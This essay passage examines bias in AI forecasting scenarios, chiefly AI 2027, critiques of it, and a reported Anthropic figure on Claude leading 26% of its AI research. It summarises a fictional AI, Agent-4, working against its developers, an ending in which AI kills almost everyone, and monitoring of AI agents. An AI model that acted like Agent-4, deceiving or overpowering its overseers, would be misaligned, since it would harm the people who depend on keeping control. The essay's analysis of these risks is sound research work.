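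*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and colleagues, 2025) describes one course of events in great detail. A fictional American company, OpenBrain, uses each AI system it builds to speed up its research on a better one. In 2027 its system Agent-4 does research better than any human. The company's researchers then find signs that Agent-4 is working against them, while a Chinese rival is only two months behind.

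The story has two endings. In one, the company races on, and in 2030 an AI system kills almost everyone. In the other, the company slows down and humans remain in control. The first is an abrupt loss of control, and the second is close to the state in which humans keep control of widely used AI. AI does not remain limited in either ending.

The authors say they wrote the first period, up to mid-2025, then the next, and so on until they reached an ending, then threw that version away and started again. They also drew on about 25 tabletop exercises and feedback from more than 100 people. They write, "We weren't trying to reach any particular ending," and if so, the scenario was not backcast from its catastrophic ending.

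The hopeful ending is closer to reasoning back from a fixed outcome. After finishing the catastrophe, the authors went back to the branching point and wrote what they thought would most probably lead to humans staying in control. If the inflation argument applies to them at all, it implies that they came to overestimate the probability that humans stay in control.

Writing the second ending may have reduced bias in the same way as explaining how a second baseball team could win, which removed most or all of the bias when people found that team plausible. It would help less with readers who find the slowdown far-fetched, just as the volunteers found a Marlins win far-fetched. It would also do little to reduce bias about the first part of the story, which both endings share.

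Writing forward also has problems. The authors knew how their first attempt had ended when they wrote the second. Readers also get a vivid account of an ending, however the authors reached it. Daniel Kokotajlo, the lead author, told Jasmine Sun in an interview that the content was a best guess at what would happen, but that the blogger Scott Alexander then rewrote the text several times to make it more engaging. Better stories tend to increase hindsight bias, and they may also make imagined futures seem more likely.

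The authors defend the method partly as a way to learn, saying that describing the whole picture can show them that a possibility is more or less likely than they had thought. This is reasonable, since people can learn by thinking through what they already know, but their most detailed description was of a single path.

### The most likely story and the median forecast

Many readers took the title to mean that the authors expected human-level AI in 2027. In a note they added in November 2025, the authors explain that 2027 was their mode, the single most likely year, and that their medians, the dates by which they thought the chance was 50%, were somewhat later. Replying to readers on the blog of the AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario, Kokotajlo recalled that his median had been 2028 and Eli Lifland's 2030 or 2032. One reader answered that he was far from the only person to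 read 2027 as a confident prediction.

A story built by choosing the most plausible next step each time will usually reach its outcome sooner than its writers' median forecast, even if they judge every step correctly. Suppose AI development has ten stages of three months each, and each stage has a 20% chance of a one-year delay, for example from a war over chips or a new law. At every stage, the most plausible next step is that there is no delay, so the story takes 30 months.

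That story is the most likely single story, but its probability is only about 11%. The median number of delays is two, so the median forecast is 54 months. Adding two particular delays would make the story's timing more realistic but the story less likely, because nobody can know which two stages will be delayed.

A reader can therefore accept the scenario as the authors' best single guess and still expect events to take much longer, since the date on the most likely path may differ from the expected date.

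### Long odds, missing defences and the uses of a scenario

In *The “AI 2027” Scenario*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus compares the scenario to the Linda problem, because people love concrete, vivid stories but are poor at judging probabilities from them. He also complains that the authors don't weigh their story against alternatives. He attributes the scenario's persuasiveness to its narrative technique rather than its forecasting.

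The comparison is fair as a warning, but Marcus doesn't present any measurements of what readers believed before and after reading the scenario.

He then supposes that the catastrophe requires eight independent conditions, each with a 5% chance. Multiplying these chances gives about 4 in 100 billion, so he calls the chance of the catastrophe happening within a decade indistinguishable from zero.

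The result depends heavily on Marcus's simplifying assumption that the conditions are independent. If AI systems become very good at AI research, several of the later conditions become more likely too. Suppose the first condition has a 5% chance, and each of the other seven has a 50% chance once the earlier ones have happened. The product is then about 0.04%, which is ten million times his figure. That is still small, but it covers only one route to the ending. To show that the ending is almost impossible, he would have to add the probabilities of the other routes.

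In *My response to AI 2027*, Vitalik Buterin (2025), a co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain, criticises one step in the story, in which the leading AI gains enormous powers while everyone else's ability to defend themselves hardly changes. The story has cures for cancer and ageing by 2029, yet biological weapons kill nearly everyone in 2030.

He lists defences that such a world should have. Better air filtering and ventilation might reduce the spread of an airborne disease by a factor of 4, immediate warnings to infected people by another factor of 3, and a modest boost to people's immune systems by another factor of 1.5. Together these would reduce transmission 18-fold, which he thinks would be enough to stop even measles. The risk that an attack would partly fail could also deter an AI system that already has a strong position to lose.

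A writer following the attacker through the story can easily miss a branch like this. But Buterin says his defences need local control of physical security, defences that the leading AI can't hack all at once, and people who still want to defend themselves. *AI 2027* gives some reason to doubt that these conditions would hold, since OpenBrain has put Agent-4 in charge of the company's own cybersecurity. Buterin's objection also lowers the probability of a quick and complete AI victory more than the probability of disempowerment in general, because physical defences such as air filters wouldn't help a parliament that can no longer run its tax system.

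The AI Futures Project, which wrote the scenario, has since argued for a use of scenarios that depends less on probability. Its *Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy* asks people who propose a policy to write a plausible story in which it makes the world better. Someone who wants to retrain workers after AI takes their jobs would have to say which jobs those workers would move to, and what happens when AI can do those jobs too. Someone who wants to "beat China" would have to say what the winner does next.

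The group gives an example from its own work. While writing a scenario of how the United States should act, the group wanted the country to agree with China on a pause in AI development. They realised that each side would need technology to verify that the other was complying, and that much of this technology didn't exist yet, so they added an emergency programme earlier in the story to develop it. This is backcasting in its original sense, because they chose an ending they wanted and worked out what had to start early, without needing to believe that the pause was likely.

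The AI Futures Project also concedes much of the psychological objection. It warns that writing a scenario in great detail may make authors overestimate its likelihood, because it becomes easier to imagine than scenarios they haven't written. It calls anchoring on one scenario perhaps the biggest risk of the method, and recommends writing several scenarios with different starting conditions and choosing policies that would work in many of them.

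Testing a plan this way is worthwhile even if the scenario is unlikely, just as a premortem can find a real flaw in a plan that would probably have succeeded. But probability matters when a government has to choose between plans. If a measure is expensive and helps only in one scenario, the government needs to know whether the probability of that scenario is 20% or 0.04%.

### One figure with two readings

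In September 2026 the AI company Anthropic announced that its model Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development, up from less than 1% in February. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* explains that this number is based on a scale from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (full autonomy). At AL4, called "leads", a person gives the AI a broad instruction and oversees it while it does most of the task. More than 90% of the work was at AL3 or above, where AI at least collaborates with people. None of the work Anthropic measured had reached AL5.

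A workshop member who has just written the history of disempowerment would find much to use in current AI development. AI systems are taking over the work of building AI systems, and their share of it has grown very quickly. Yeni Şafak's *Claude now leads 26% of Anthropic AI research* reports Anthropic's view that the increase could signal progress towards recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems develop more advanced successors with less and less human involvement. About 30,000 AI agents worked at any one time on the company's most-used internal platform. An automated system flagged around 100,000 records of their activity each week for further checks, and only about 50 of these reached a human.

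A member who has written the history of continued human control could use the same announcement. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* stresses that humans remain involved and that Anthropic doesn't claim Claude can build its successor alone. A monitor checked every action by the agents before it took effect and blocked about one decision in 47,000. On this reading, the 50 weekly cases reflect a sensible division of labour, in which software sorts the routine cases and people look at the serious ones.

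Both members have the facts right but, like Fischhoff's students, weigh them differently depending on the ending they have in mind. To use the figure as evidence, they need to estimate how likely such an announcement would be in worlds heading for each of the four states. The table uses the earlier starting probabilities and invented values for these estimates.

| State in 2050 | Before the announcement | Chance of such an announcement | After the announcement |
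|---|---|---|---|
| Gradual human disempowerment | 10% | 60% | 12.9% |
| Abrupt loss of control to AI | 5% | 70% | 7.5% |
| Humans keep control of widely used AI | 50% | 60% | 64.5% |
| AI remains limited in its role | 35% | 20% | 15.1% |

The probability of disempowerment of either kind rises from 15% to about 20%, so the worried member is right that the announcement counts in favour of it. But the probability of continued human control rises more, from 50% to 64.5%, and that outcome remains five times as likely as gradual disempowerment. With these numbers, the announcement is mainly evidence against a future in which AI remains limited.

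The worried member could reply that a society on course to keep control would have been more careful by now, so the 60% for continued human control should be 30%. The total probability of disempowerment would then be about 30%. The two members now disagree specifically about how quickly companies would hand AI research to AI in a world where humans stay in charge.

According to The Decoder, a technology news site, Anthropic's June 2026 essay *When AI builds itself* describes three futures that could follow from the same trend. The trend could stall, which the company considers unlikely because it sees no sign of flattening. AI could keep making research more efficient while people decide its direction, the path the company sees itself on. Or AI systems could improve themselves without people. Even this third future would amount to disempowerment only if humans also lost influence over the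 rest of society.

The figure also has weaknesses as a measurement. Anthropic rated its own work from internal messages and documents. Business Today reports that the company acknowledges the lack of standard methods and the risk of using AI to evaluate AI work. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, had criticised an earlier Anthropic risk report for relying on a survey of model use that gave little evidence about overall risk.

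METR also pointed out that AI could speed up AI research substantially before fully automating it, and that the faster pace could itself add to the danger. The absence of any work at AL5 is therefore less reassuring than it sounds.

Neither member can learn from the 26% whether people could still take the work back. A better measure would be how often supervisors reject what Claude produces, or how well a research team manages for a month without it. Kulveit and colleagues propose similar measures for society as a whole, such as the share of major corporate decisions made primarily by AI systems and how far democratic procedures still affect outcomes. The second would probably better distinguish disempowerment from continued control, because companies could use AI heavily in either case.

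### When the starting estimate is too low

According to the inflation argument, estimates can rise too far, but people may also start too low. If they judge probability by how easily examples come to mind, they are likely to underestimate something that has never happened. Similarly, Kulveit and colleagues write that society's dependence on human work is hard to appreciate because nobody has seen a society without it.

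Some evidence suggests that forecasters have underestimated AI progress. The Forecasting Research Institute, which surveys experts and skilled forecasters, said in 2026 that recent benchmark results suggested its median expert was underestimating it substantially.

One step in the dispute over *AI 2027* supports the same conclusion. Marcus thought there was only a small chance of reliable AI agents that truly advance AI research by the end of 2025. He may have been right about the date, since Claude led less than 1% of Anthropic's research in February 2026. But by August the share was 26%, so if that measurement is roughly right, this step came months rather than decades late.

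Underestimating AI progress is different from underestimating disempowerment. Someone who learns that AI is advancing faster than she thought should take probability mainly from the state in which AI remains limited, as in the table. With the table's starting numbers, some of that probability goes to disempowerment, but more goes to continued human control. She would need separate evidence about how institutions respond to fast progress to change the balance between the two.

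A low starting point is a reason to look for the missing considerations, but it doesn't make an unreliable method reliable. The members can look for those considerations for all four states.

### How to measure the effect of AI scenarios

Experiments with ball games, elections, illnesses and wars can't show how many percentage points a scenario about AI adds to an estimate. A direct test would randomly assign participants to explain gradual disempowerment, explain continued human control, read a published scenario, or do an unrelated task. They would give probabilities for all four states before the task, immediately after it and a month later.

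If the people who explained disempowerment and the people who explained continued control changed their probability estimates in opposite directions, at least part of the change came from the assigned ending. If both groups' estimates moved the same way, the participants might have learned something about AI in general. The follow-up would show whether the change lasts long enough to affect decisions.

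The test would need more people than most of the classic experiments had. Suppose individual estimates typically differ from the average by about 20 percentage points, and the task raises estimates by 5 points. The experimenters would then need about 250 people in each of two groups to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference from final estimates alone. Comparing each person's estimates before and after would reduce that number. Finding 250 AI researchers for each group would still be difficult, so the experimenters would probably have to start with other participants and test experts in a smaller study.

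The same design would work with language models, which matters if people use them to write scenarios or estimate probabilities. One copy of a model could write the history of gradual disempowerment, another the history of continued control, and a third nothing. Each would then give its four probabilities. Researchers could repeat this thousands of times with different wordings. If the probabilities shifted towards the assigned ending, anyone who uses a model as an outside judge should ask it in a fresh conversation, without the history. The result wouldn't show how people respond, because a model could shift for different reasons.
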